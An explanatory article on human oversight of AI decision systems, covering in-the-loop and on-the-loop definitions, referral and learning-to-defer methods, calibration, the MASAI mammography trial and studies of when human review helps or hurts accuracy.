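# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI systems and proposals to widen it to experts and the public

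## What human-in-the-loop oversight means

In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person must act, usually by approving or deciding, before the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes effect. For example, a benefits agency may receive more applications than its staff can examine closely. Software scores each application for how likely it is to contain an error or a false statement. A caseworker reads the score and the file, then decides whether to open an investigation. Radiologists, lenders, hiring managers and drone operators work in similar arrangements.

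Human oversight, the broader term, is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce harm. Governments now invoke human control of AI as a principle. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), for example, the UK Prime Minister's Office urges nations to agree that humans must always retain control. This general principle does not specify who has control, when they have it, or what power they have to stop the system.

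### If the caseworker does nothing

A simple way to tell these arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing, for example because the caseworker is off sick for a week and nobody covers.

- Human-in-the-loop: the scored applications pile up, and no investigation starts until somebody decides to start one.
- Human-on-the-loop: the software opens investigations by itself as the scores come in. A caseworker watching the list could cancel any of them, but this week nobody is watching, and the letters go out.
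- Full automation: the letters go out, and they would have gone out with the caseworker at the desk, because nobody there has the means to stop them.

Paul Scharre, an analyst of military robotics, drew the same distinctions in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, published in War on the Rocks. Some machines stop and wait for a person, some run while a person can still step in, and some run with nobody able to intervene. These categories don't depend on how intelligent the machine is or how much is at stake. A landmine and a toaster both work without a human once somebody has switched them on. Scharre also insisted that the labels apply to a particular function, not a whole machine. The agency's software might have a human in the loop for investigations, waiting for a caseworker before starting one, but be fully automated for payments, releasing them on every low-scoring application without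 review.

Common usage is looser. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, searched decades of engineering and computing documents and listed ten meanings of "human in the loop" alone. One comes from the European Commission's expert group on AI, which in 2019 took the phrase to mean that a person *can* intervene in every decision cycle of a system. A caseworker who could cancel any investigation but did not have to approve it would be in the loop by that definition and only on the loop by Scharre's. If the caseworker were ill, investigations would go ahead without review, whereas a system that required approval would wait. Anderson and Fort would rather replace the terms altogether. While the terms remain in use, readers learn little from a claim that a system "has a human in the loop" unless they are also told what the system does when the human does not respond.

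### From missile control to machine learning

The loop was originally an engineer's control loop, the circuit through which a machine measures and corrects its own error. Anderson and Fort found the earliest printed use of "human in the loop" in a 1958 report by the US Naval Research Laboratory, and most early uses concerned the precision and stability of missile fire-control systems. The engineers behind the idea treated the operator as a component. They wanted the operator's task to be as simple as possible, ideally no more complex than an amplifier's, and they preferred a mechanical part wherever one would do. Monitoring the machine for safety was a separate, secondary role.

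The theory of that secondary role came largely from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance while a computer handles part of the work. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gave a general account of "supervisory control", the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The term comes from the office, where a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. A supervisor of machines likewise plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes where necessary, and learns from the result to plan better.

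Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" while the doors are closing automatically. The doors would have shut if the operator had done nothing, so the forerunner of today's human-in-the-loop oversight includes much that Scharre would call human-on-the-loop.

The benefits caseworker has a narrower job than Sheridan's supervisor, monitoring and intervening but doing none of the planning and little of the learning. In a typical agency, somebody else decides what the score should predict and what counts as a high score, and somebody else may learn, months later, whether the investigations found anything.

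In machine learning, the phrase gained a second meaning. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, traces the idea from supervisory control to interface design and then to systems that learn from human feedback. In that setting, workers who label pictures to train a vision system are "humans in the loop", and so is anyone who trains a spam filter by marking emails as spam. Anderson and Fort found that this usage had appeared in print by 1993.

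Labelling data to train a system is different from overseeing it. For example, a clerk might mark an agency's old files "overpaid" or "correct" so that developers can train the scoring software. The clerk influences every future score but cannot stop any of them. The caseworker can stop a particular investigation, but doing so doesn't change how the software scores the next case. Rahwan similarly distinguishes between helping to *improve* a system's accuracy and helping to *regulate* its behaviour, which is oversight. One person may do both, since an agency can retrain its software on its caseworkers' decisions. The software is then trained on their careless approvals as well as their careful corrections.

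### Correcting the machine and answering for it

Rahwan gives the human in the loop two functions. One is to spot misbehaviour and correct it. In Rahwan's example, a typing error in the age field leads a credit-scoring system to reject an adult as ineligible, and a person might notice the mistake from the applicant's photograph. Similarly, someone at the benefits agency might type a monthly wage into the box for weekly pay. The software would record a higher income than the applicant declared, and a caseworker could quickly correct the error by checking the payslip.

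The human's other function is to be accountable. Rahwan argues that if a fully autonomous system harms people, nobody can punish the algorithm, whereas a person who will bear the consequences has a reason to keep mistakes rare. That person need not be close to the decision. Rahwan includes both the drone operator in a tight loop and the programmers of an autonomous vehicle, whose development loop takes years.

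An organisation can have the second function without the first. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes two cases close to the benefits example in which public agencies had someone to hold responsible but corrected few errors. Australia's Robodebt scheme, from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax office data and sent out debt notices where the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under internal targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. In Poland, from 2014 to 2019, public employment offices used software to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little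 training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

Rahwan worried that even a diligent expert in the loop cannot decide whose interests a system should favour when it shapes the news or traffic of a whole country. He therefore proposed "society-in-the-loop", in which society decides the values and trade-offs of such systems and monitors whether the systems comply with them.

### Handover, error detection and synergy

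Judging that oversight failed in Australia and Poland requires a standard of success. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent attempt to set one. Twenty researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law wrote it, and most of the groundwork dates from a 2025 seminar in Germany. The paper defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when warranted by professional judgment, established criteria or the law.

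Oversight is "deliberate" only if the agency assigns people to the job, trains them and gives them a place in the organisation. A caseworker who happens to notice an odd score is not a system of oversight. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so counting reviewers or their disagreements with the machine is not enough to show that it works.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the benefits agency, the software passes an application to the caseworker unscored when the income records contradict the declared income or the applicant describes an undocumented hardship. The EDPS uses much the same example but cautions against assuming that this handover will happen. A system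 may register high uncertainty and still produce an output because nobody built a mechanism for it to defer.

Error detection is harder because the software does not flag the error, and the score for the applicant with the misplaced wage looks like any other. The caseworker has to notice the error and decide whether to override the system, meaning to replace or reject its output. Success depends on whether the file shows the error, whether the caseworker knows enough to recognise it, and whether the override has any effect.

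Synergy, the most demanding, requires the caseworker to correct wrong scores and leave right ones alone often enough that person and machine together do better than either would alone. This is different from just catching errors. Suppose the software alone would sort 80 of 100 applications correctly, and the caseworker alone 75. The caseworker reviews the software's scores and corrects 8 of its 20 mistakes, but wrongly overrules 10 of its correct scores. Together they get 78 right, so although the caseworker spared some applicants from errors, the agency would have made fewer mistakes by following the software throughout.

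Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and overrule the system too rarely. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. For example, a caseworker might read an ordinary gap in someone's payslips as a sign of concealment because the score is high, or treat a real discrepancy as harmless because the score is low.

Automation bias also limits what the do-nothing test can show. The file waited until the caseworker acted, but if the caseworker accepts the score mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS regards the process as equivalent in effect to an automated one, and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for it. Sheridan and Hennessy had already identified a root of the problem in 1984. An operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is.

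### Oversight in three layers

Even an alert caseworker could not catch some errors. For example, the software's document reader might misread payslips in foreign languages, so that applicants who submit them tend to get high scores. In any single file, the result would look like a plausible discrepancy. Somebody would see the pattern only by comparing scores across thousands of applications, which is not the caseworker's job and which usually requires records the caseworker cannot see.

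For this reason Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. The caseworker sees the garbled payslip, disregards the score and judges the application independently. In systemic oversight, people review the system's behaviour over days or weeks and change the system itself. An analyst at the agency compares scores between groups of applicants, finds the jump for foreign-language documents, and has the developers repair or retrain the software. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer who receives a series of complaints from migrants' advice centres can examine whether the scoring amounts to discrimination and can order the agency to suspend it.

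The layers depend on each other. An analyst may not know that payslips are the cause until caseworkers report what they keep seeing. If a caseworker corrects the same fault forty times without reporting it, those forty applicants are protected but the fault remains. The layers are roles, so one person can fill several. A caseworker uses the software when sorting applications and oversees it when rejecting a score or reporting a pattern.

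The EDPS briefing concentrates on real-time oversight as the most consequential kind, because it is the last chance to intervene before an output takes effect. This is right for the individual applicant, since repairing the system next month does not undo a decision sent this month. But it assumes that the person reviewing an output can see the fault, which is less often true the more a system's faults lie in patterns across many outputs. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), which is about the US Department of Defense, concludes that the loop was a helpful idea for simple, linear systems but has outlived its usefulness as systems have become more complex. The layered scheme is a milder response to the same difficulty, because it keeps the person reviewing each output and adds others who can see what that person cannot.

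Adding people can make it less clear who is responsible. Gaube and colleagues tried out their scheme on paper by documenting oversight in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They did not measure whether harm fell. The hiring case involved software that scores recorded job interviews and does worse when the sound is poor and the applicant's first language is not English. Writing down who was supposed to do what revealed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally designated overseers, since each could assume the other was watching.

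## How cases reach a human reviewer

A caseworker at a benefits agency can correct a wrong score only if the application reaches them. Some organisations send every case to a person, some send only the doubtful ones, and some wait for a complaint. That choice determines which errors even a good reviewer can catch.

### Five arrangements

When a person must approve every case, the caseworker receives each application with its score before anything happens, and can accept the score, reject it or ask for more documents. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, works the same way if it asks permission before each action. Every scored application gets reviewed, but some people may drop out before scoring, for example if the online form rejects foreign addresses. Sending every case to a reviewer also doesn't prove that the reviewer checks it. The EDPS cites an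 audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This could mean that the system is good or that the officers have stopped questioning it. For serious decisions, an organisation can add a second reviewer, who either checks the first reviewer's decision or judges the case without seeing that decision.

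Under referral, the software decides the cases it scores with high confidence and passes the rest to a caseworker. The caseworker gets fewer but harder cases and can decide each one before any letter goes out, but never sees the cases the software decided wrongly with high confidence.

Random sampling sends some cases to a reviewer even when the system is confident in its decision. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a day and staff check 200 at random, normally after the letters have gone out. If 3% of decisions are wrong, the sample will contain about six of that day's 300 errors. Staff can reverse those six, but the other 294 stand. The sample is more useful for judging the system than for correcting individual decisions, because it includes confident decisions and so lets the agency estimate how often they are wrong. It provides little information about small groups. If 50 applicants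 that day sent payslips in a foreign language, the sample will include one of them on average. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) therefore recommends drawing samples that represent different groups, and checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

In live monitoring, also called human-on-the-loop oversight, the supervisor usually sees a summary, such as the number of investigations opened each hour, and may have a stop control that halts everything at once. The supervisor would notice a jump from 40 investigations an hour to 400, but not four wrong ones among the usual 40. Some errors also take effect before anyone can react, and the supervisor may be distracted. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a television show on her phone.

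Review after a complaint includes the applicant's own account, which the other arrangements often lack. A caseworker who receives the complaint and a correct payslip can reverse the decision and repay the money, though the applicant may have missed a month's rent by then. The law determines whether an applicant has a right to such a review. Even where the right exists, complaints are a skewed sample of errors, because people tend not to complain if they were overpaid, do not know that software was involved, or cannot face another form.

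An agency can combine these methods. For example, it might refer doubtful applications to a reviewer, check a sample of those the AI system was confident about, and hear complaints about both. Referral requires the most calculation, because someone has to decide how doubtful a case must be before a person sees it.

### When a referral is worth its cost

Let L be the cost of an error, p the software's probability of being right about a case, e the rate at which caseworkers get cases wrong, and c the cost of one review. If the software decides alone, the expected cost of error is L(1 − p). If a caseworker decides, the agency pays c for the review and still expects to lose L·e through the caseworker's own mistakes. So it should refer the case when

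L(1 − p) > L·e + c

Suppose an error costs 1,000 euros, caseworkers are wrong 5% of the time and a review costs 20 euros. Sending a case to a caseworker then has an expected cost of 50 + 20 = 70 euros, and leaving it to the software costs more than that whenever p is below 93%. A case at 90% goes to a person because its expected cost with the software is 100 euros, while a case at 96% stays with the software, at an expected cost of 40 euros.

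The threshold depends heavily on what the agency counts as the cost of an error. If it counts only the staff time needed to correct the error, say 200 euros, the threshold drops to 85% and many doubtful cases no longer reach a reviewer. Including the applicant's lost rent raises the threshold again. Using a single L for every error is also a simplification, because paying a false claim and refusing an honest one do different amounts of harm.

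An early version of the rule, which C. K. Chow studied in 1970, applied a fixed penalty to every case the machine declined to decide. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, let the penalty depend on the human's mistakes, with an optional extra penalty for asking. A fixed penalty doesn't account for the possibility that a caseworker will make the wrong decision.

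### When the probability is wrong

The rule assumes that p is accurate. That is safe if the software is well calibrated, meaning that of the cases it scores at 93%, it gets about 93% right. Language models often are not well calibrated. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 several sets of questions and had them report how likely each answer was to be right. The models' reported confidence averaged 88%, but their accuracy averaged 79%.

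The models were most overconfident on hard questions. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, they put their chance of being right at 34% on average, but the true figure was under 10%. On easy tests they were underconfident. An agency that relied on such a model would refer too few hard cases to reviewers and too many easy ones. If the software reports 95% confidence on an application when its real chance of being right is 85%, the rule leaves the case with the software at an expected cost of 150 euros, although a review would have cost 70.

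If the software consistently overstates its confidence, the agency can easily correct for it. For example, if cases scored at 97% are right 93% of the time, the agency can move the threshold to 97%. Scores that rank cases in the wrong order are harder to fix. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) argues that choosing which cases to hand over depends on giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and that good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for making that choice. Software that gives every application 80%, and is right on 80% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help the agency find the 20% it gets wrong. Ranking is enough if the agency only wants to fill a fixed number of review slots with the cases most likely to be wrong, but applying the cost rule also requires the actual probabilities.

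Neither repair catches errors that the software makes with full confidence. If the software misreads a foreign payslip but scores it at 99%, any threshold that sent that file to a caseworker would also send almost every other file. The EDPS describes a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A system that does not detect the truck produces no low score to trigger a handover. This is the practical reason to sample cases that are not referred, since the agency will otherwise keep measuring its software on the cases the software already marks as difficult.

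### Training the software to choose

The simple rule also assumes that caseworkers are equally reliable on every case. Suppose they get 97% of housing-cost claims right but only 60% of claims from self-employed people with irregular income, while the software gets 90% and 70%. A confidence threshold would send the self-employed claims to caseworkers first, even though the software is more accurate on them. Setting aside the cost of review, the software should keep those claims and refer the housing-cost ones. "Learning to defer" methods train the software to compare its own likely accuracy with the caseworkers' when deciding which cases to refer.

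The training data contain, for each past case, the file, the correct answer and the answer a human gave. Mozannar and Sontag add "refer" to the list of answers the software can give, and train it to minimise

loss = −log q(correct answer) − h · log q(refer)

where q is the probability the software assigns to each option, and h is 1 if the human was right about that case and 0 if not. The first term penalises the software for putting little weight on the correct answer. The second penalises it for putting little weight on referral when the human would have got the case right, and disappears when the human was wrong. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the best possible solution to this problem makes the same choices as the ideal rule, which refers a case when the human's chance of being right is at least as high as the software's. Real software, trained on limited data, can only approximate it.

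Training the software together with the rule for referring cases to a human can work better than training it normally and then comparing its accuracy with a separate estimate of the human's. Mozannar and Sontag show this with a constructed example that has two groups of cases. The human is perfect on the larger group, and the software is too simple to fit both. When the software is trained alone, it does badly on each group. Joint training refers the larger group to the human, so the software only has to fit the smaller one, which it does well.

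Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that this specialisation makes the software worst at the cases it expects to pass on, so an organisation runs a serious risk of wrong decisions if its reviewers are off sick and the software has to decide those cases itself. For a public agency, this risk seems to outweigh the advantages of specialisation, since staff shortages are common and a benefits claim cannot wait indefinitely.

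The referral method can also affect how accurately the reviewer judges cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three referral methods on chest X-rays, with training data in which about 3% of images belonged to the rarer class. When the target was to refer 10% of all images, the methods referred between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each, varying how evenly the images were split between two types. Participants who saw a heavily one-sided set did worse on the more common type, possibly because a long run of the same answer made them doubt their judgement. The result may not carry over to radiologists, but it counts against treating e as a constant that the referral method doesn't affect.

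Reviewers' accuracy also varies over the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a method that tracks a reviewer's recent record and sends fewer cases as accuracy falls. On chest X-rays it scored 0.84, against 0.79 for a standard method, on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, the radiologist was simulated, and the researchers had amplified the simulated fatigue to tell the methods apart. They have not yet tested the method with working clinicians. They acknowledge that the software takes over more decisions when the reviewer tires, which reduces human oversight just when the software's mistakes would be hardest to notice.

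All these methods have either the software or a person decide each case. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which this wastes information. The software and the expert each have a different piece of information, and each alone is right half the time. Dividing the cases between them never raises accuracy above half, but combining their information does. A caseworker with information the software lacks might help more by supplying it than by taking over the case.

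### Fifteen reviewers or five

The agency also needs enough caseworkers to review the referrals. Suppose that 12% of its 10,000 daily applications fall below the threshold. At six minutes each, those 1,200 referrals take 120 hours to review, which requires 15 people working eight hours with no breaks. If the agency has only five, they have two minutes per case.

The agency could accept two-minute reviews, but they would change the numbers in the rule. Suppose a hurried review costs only 7 euros and caseworkers get 15% of cases wrong. A referral then has an expected cost of 157 euros instead of 70, and is worthwhile only when p is below about 84%. Many of the 1,200 cases would be better left to the software. Alternatively, the five caseworkers could keep their six minutes and review the 400 cases where review helps most, leaving to the software 800 that the original rule would have referred.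 The shortage of reviewer time has a cost either way, and an agency that keeps the 12% figure while shortening reviews hides where that cost falls.

Standard learning-to-defer methods ignore limits on reviewers' time. If one analyst is better than the software and every other analyst, the ideal assignment under these methods sends that analyst every case. Alves and colleagues instead estimate how likely each reviewer is to be right on each case, then assign cases in batches to minimise the total cost of errors within each person's available hours. Those hours can change from day to day without retraining the software. In tests on fraud alerts, this method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives. However, the tests used nine simulated analysts, because few large public datasets include several people's judgments of the same cases.

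### One radiologist or two: the MASAI trial

Swedish researchers have tested a referral design on real patients in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, which is hard to do when breast radiologists are scarce. The researchers studied whether software could decide which images need a second reader.

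A cancer screening trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at after a first reading without the marks. The radiologists made every decision about whether to call a woman back for further tests.

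The researchers deliberately invited automation bias by showing radiologists the score. They expected radiologists to look harder at high-scoring images and to raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring ones. In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, 1.5% of each group were called back and turned out not to have cancer.

Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women over the whole trial, against 5.0 in the control group, and did 44% fewer readings, according to figures collected in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Finding more cancers is not a clear gain if screening misses others, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*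 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported fewer missed cancers with AI support, 82 against 93. The difference could easily be chance, since the ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, and the confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 18%. The trial therefore shows that dropping most second readings did not make screening appreciably worse on this measure, but it does not show whether screening improved.

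In the interim results, radiologists found 244 cancers with AI support, 208 of them in examinations with a score of 10. The other 36 were in examinations that only one radiologist read, including six among the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7. Letting software clear those low-scoring examinations by itself would have eliminated 30,464 readings but left the six cancers undetected at that screening.

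Referral can miss cases here too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* examined earlier screenings and found that the software version used in MASAI had given the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, a single reader would have examined the rest. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but to no more of the interval cancers.

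The saving in radiologists' time is less certain than the reduction in readings, because the trial counted readings but did not time them. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) calculated that reading screening mammograms takes only 9% of the working time of radiologists at Norwegian breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers on every image would reduce that to 4.5%. If AI also raised the share of women called back from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would take more time than the software had saved. In MASAI's interim analysis, the rise was small, from 2.0% to 2.2%.

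Nobody yet knows whether the extra detections save lives, because the MASAI trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless tumours. The images came from one make of machine, one AI product scored them, and mostly experienced radiologists read them at a single centre. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calls for a randomised repeat in a second health system. The radiologists had both the AI's sorting of cases and its marks on suspicious areas, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from each.

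The MASAI trial is even weaker evidence for a benefits agency. A radiologist read every examination, so the trial did not test what happens to the 88% of applications that no caseworker sees. The researchers could also count missed cancers, because a missed tumour usually grows until somebody diagnoses it and a cancer registry records it. If the software confidently but wrongly refuses an honest applicant, that person may give up, and the agency will not count the error unless it samples its refusals.

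## When human review improves accuracy and when it reduces it

Human review raises accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce by overriding correct decisions. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a benefits application contains an error, simple algebra shows how accurate the reviewer must be.

### The override condition

Let *a* be the software's accuracy when it works alone. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs. The final decision is right if the software was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the software was wrong and the reviewer stepped in:

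joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Review helps if this is greater than *a*, which means that (1 − a)d must be greater than af. Rearranged, the condition is

d / f > a / (1 − a)

If the software gets 900 of 1,000 applications right and 100 wrong, a caseworker's review improves accuracy only if the caseworker is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. A caseworker who overturns 40% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones corrects 40 errors but introduces 45, which leaves 895 right decisions instead of 900. If they overturned only 2% of the right outputs, they would introduce just 18 errors, and 922 decisions would be right.

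Better software makes the condition harder to meet, because it leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. For a reviewer who catches 40% of errors, the limits are:

| Accuracy of software alone | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors the reviewer fixes | Review helps only if wrongful overrides stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 10% of correct outputs |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
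| 95% | 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 0.4% |

A caseworker who catches 40% of the software's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct outputs adds 22 right decisions per 1,000 cases when the software is 90% accurate. At 95% accuracy the caseworker adds one, and at 99% review results in about 16 fewer right decisions. Upgrading the software can therefore make human review harmful even if caseworkers do their job as well as before. They may also catch a smaller share of errors if the upgrade removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the subtle ones.

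The right-hand side of the condition is the odds that the software is right before anyone reviews the case. At 99% accuracy those odds are 99 to 1, and about five of every six overrides by this caseworker would be mistakes. For yes-or-no decisions, the condition is met when more than half of the overrides are right. An agency could check this by re-examining a sample of overrides. To learn how many errors its caseworkers missed, it would also have to sample the outputs they accepted.

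If a caseworker ignored the software's score and decided every file themselves, their joint accuracy would equal the caseworker's own. So a caseworker who is less accurate than the software can still improve on it, but only by overriding it when they have good grounds and otherwise accepting its score.

The condition counts all errors equally. In the example above where review lowers accuracy, suppose the 40 corrected errors were refusals of honest applicants, each costing 1,000 euros, and the 45 new errors were overpayments of 200 euros each. Review then prevents 40,000 euros of harm and causes 9,000, even though accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the harm it prevents, and by that standard this caseworker's review is useful. The catch rate and the rate of wrongful overrides can also differ between groups of applicants, so a reviewer may raise overall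 accuracy while treating one group worse.

### Human and machine against the better of the two

Experiments that measure people alone, AI alone and the two together show how often reviewers meet the condition. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The paper expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, so that results measured on different scales can be compared.

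On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by a g of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by a g of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If only accuracy on the task had mattered, the experimenters would usually have done better to let the stronger of the two work alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of g = 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by g = 0.54 relative to the AI alone. One of the pooled experiments used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone were 55% accurate, and people with AI were 69% accurate. In classifying bird pictures, the AI alone was again 73% accurate, people alone were 81%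 accurate, and people with AI were 90% accurate.

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so in each one overrides could improve on its accuracy only if participants were more than 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. They fell short of that on hotel reviews, where their own judgments were not much better than chance. On birds they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 images. Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, since they didn't test it directly.

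The type of task also mattered. Combining people with AI reduced performance on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). It may have improved performance on open-ended creative work (g = 0.19), though with only 34 results that gain could be chance. Most human-in-the-loop oversight is decision work. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three of the 106 experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

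These studies are now old, and the losses may already have been shrinking when the review ended. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a much larger synthesis by the same team, limited to generative AI. AI agents searched the literature, selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and they repeat the process as new papers appear. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.35. Excluding experiments with unusual results reduced that loss to 0.20.

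So two almost entirely separate sets of studies support the same conclusion, but the newer synthesis has its own weaknesses. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. They excluded simple predictive models, so the synthesis provides little evidence about the kind of scoring software a benefits agency is likely to use. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any single deployment. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, which fits the 2024 suggestion, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

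Research on supervising advanced AI shows the same limit. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites CriticGPT, a model OpenAI built to point out errors in computer code. CriticGPT improved the work of individual human reviewers, but the reviewers and the model together did no better than the model alone.

Whether human review is worthwhile depends on what the organisation could do instead. If it could hand the task to the software entirely, the combination should be compared with whichever does better alone, the person or the software, and adding a reviewer often looks like a waste. If the law or ordinary ethics requires a person to decide, the realistic alternative is that person working without AI, and AI help usually improves on that. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommended randomised tests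 of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

### Following the machine into its mistakes

Researchers in Beijing had 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals examine 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI diagnosis and once without, in random order. The two readings were two weeks apart so that the clinicians would be less likely to remember the scans. Their accuracy was 87.2% without AI and 96.4% with it. The least specialised group gained most, going from 79.0% to 95.5%, while experts in sports medicine went from 96.5% to 98.2%. These averages don't show how individual judgments changed.

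The AI's diagnosis was right in about 91% of the 8,000 readings, so the clinicians improved on it as well. They reached the right answer in about 67% of the readings where the AI was wrong, and departed from its diagnosis in fewer than 1% of those where it was right. That makes *d* roughly 100 times *f*, when a ratio of 10 would have been enough for the clinicians to improve on the AI.

Even so, the AI misled some of them. Without it, the same clinicians had been right in about 77% of the readings where it was wrong. In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing a wrong one from the AI, and these cases made up 45.5% of all the mistakes clinicians made with AI. Some of the 132 were probably ordinary inconsistency, because clinicians also went from wrong to right in about 0.8% of readings while looking at a wrong AI diagnosis. A correct AI diagnosis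 put a clinician right in 833 readings, so the benefit was much larger than the harm. But the AI misled clinicians at every level of expertise, and those the researchers interviewed afterwards denied that it had happened to them, with one saying that the AI's mistakes were obvious.

The harm was concentrated in scans where the AI was uncertain. When it put the probability of a tear between about 5% and 53%, clinicians did worse with its help than without it. The researchers proposed withholding the AI's diagnosis in the range where it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them, and estimated from a simulation that this would cut the misleading cases by 41.7%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) also found that withholding weak predictions can improve joint performance.

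The clinicians in Beijing worked under favourable conditions. The researchers had told them how accurate the AI was, shown them examples of its right and wrong diagnoses, displayed its confidence for every scan, and warned them not to rely on it completely. Radiologists fared much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez describes. Its 27 participants rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

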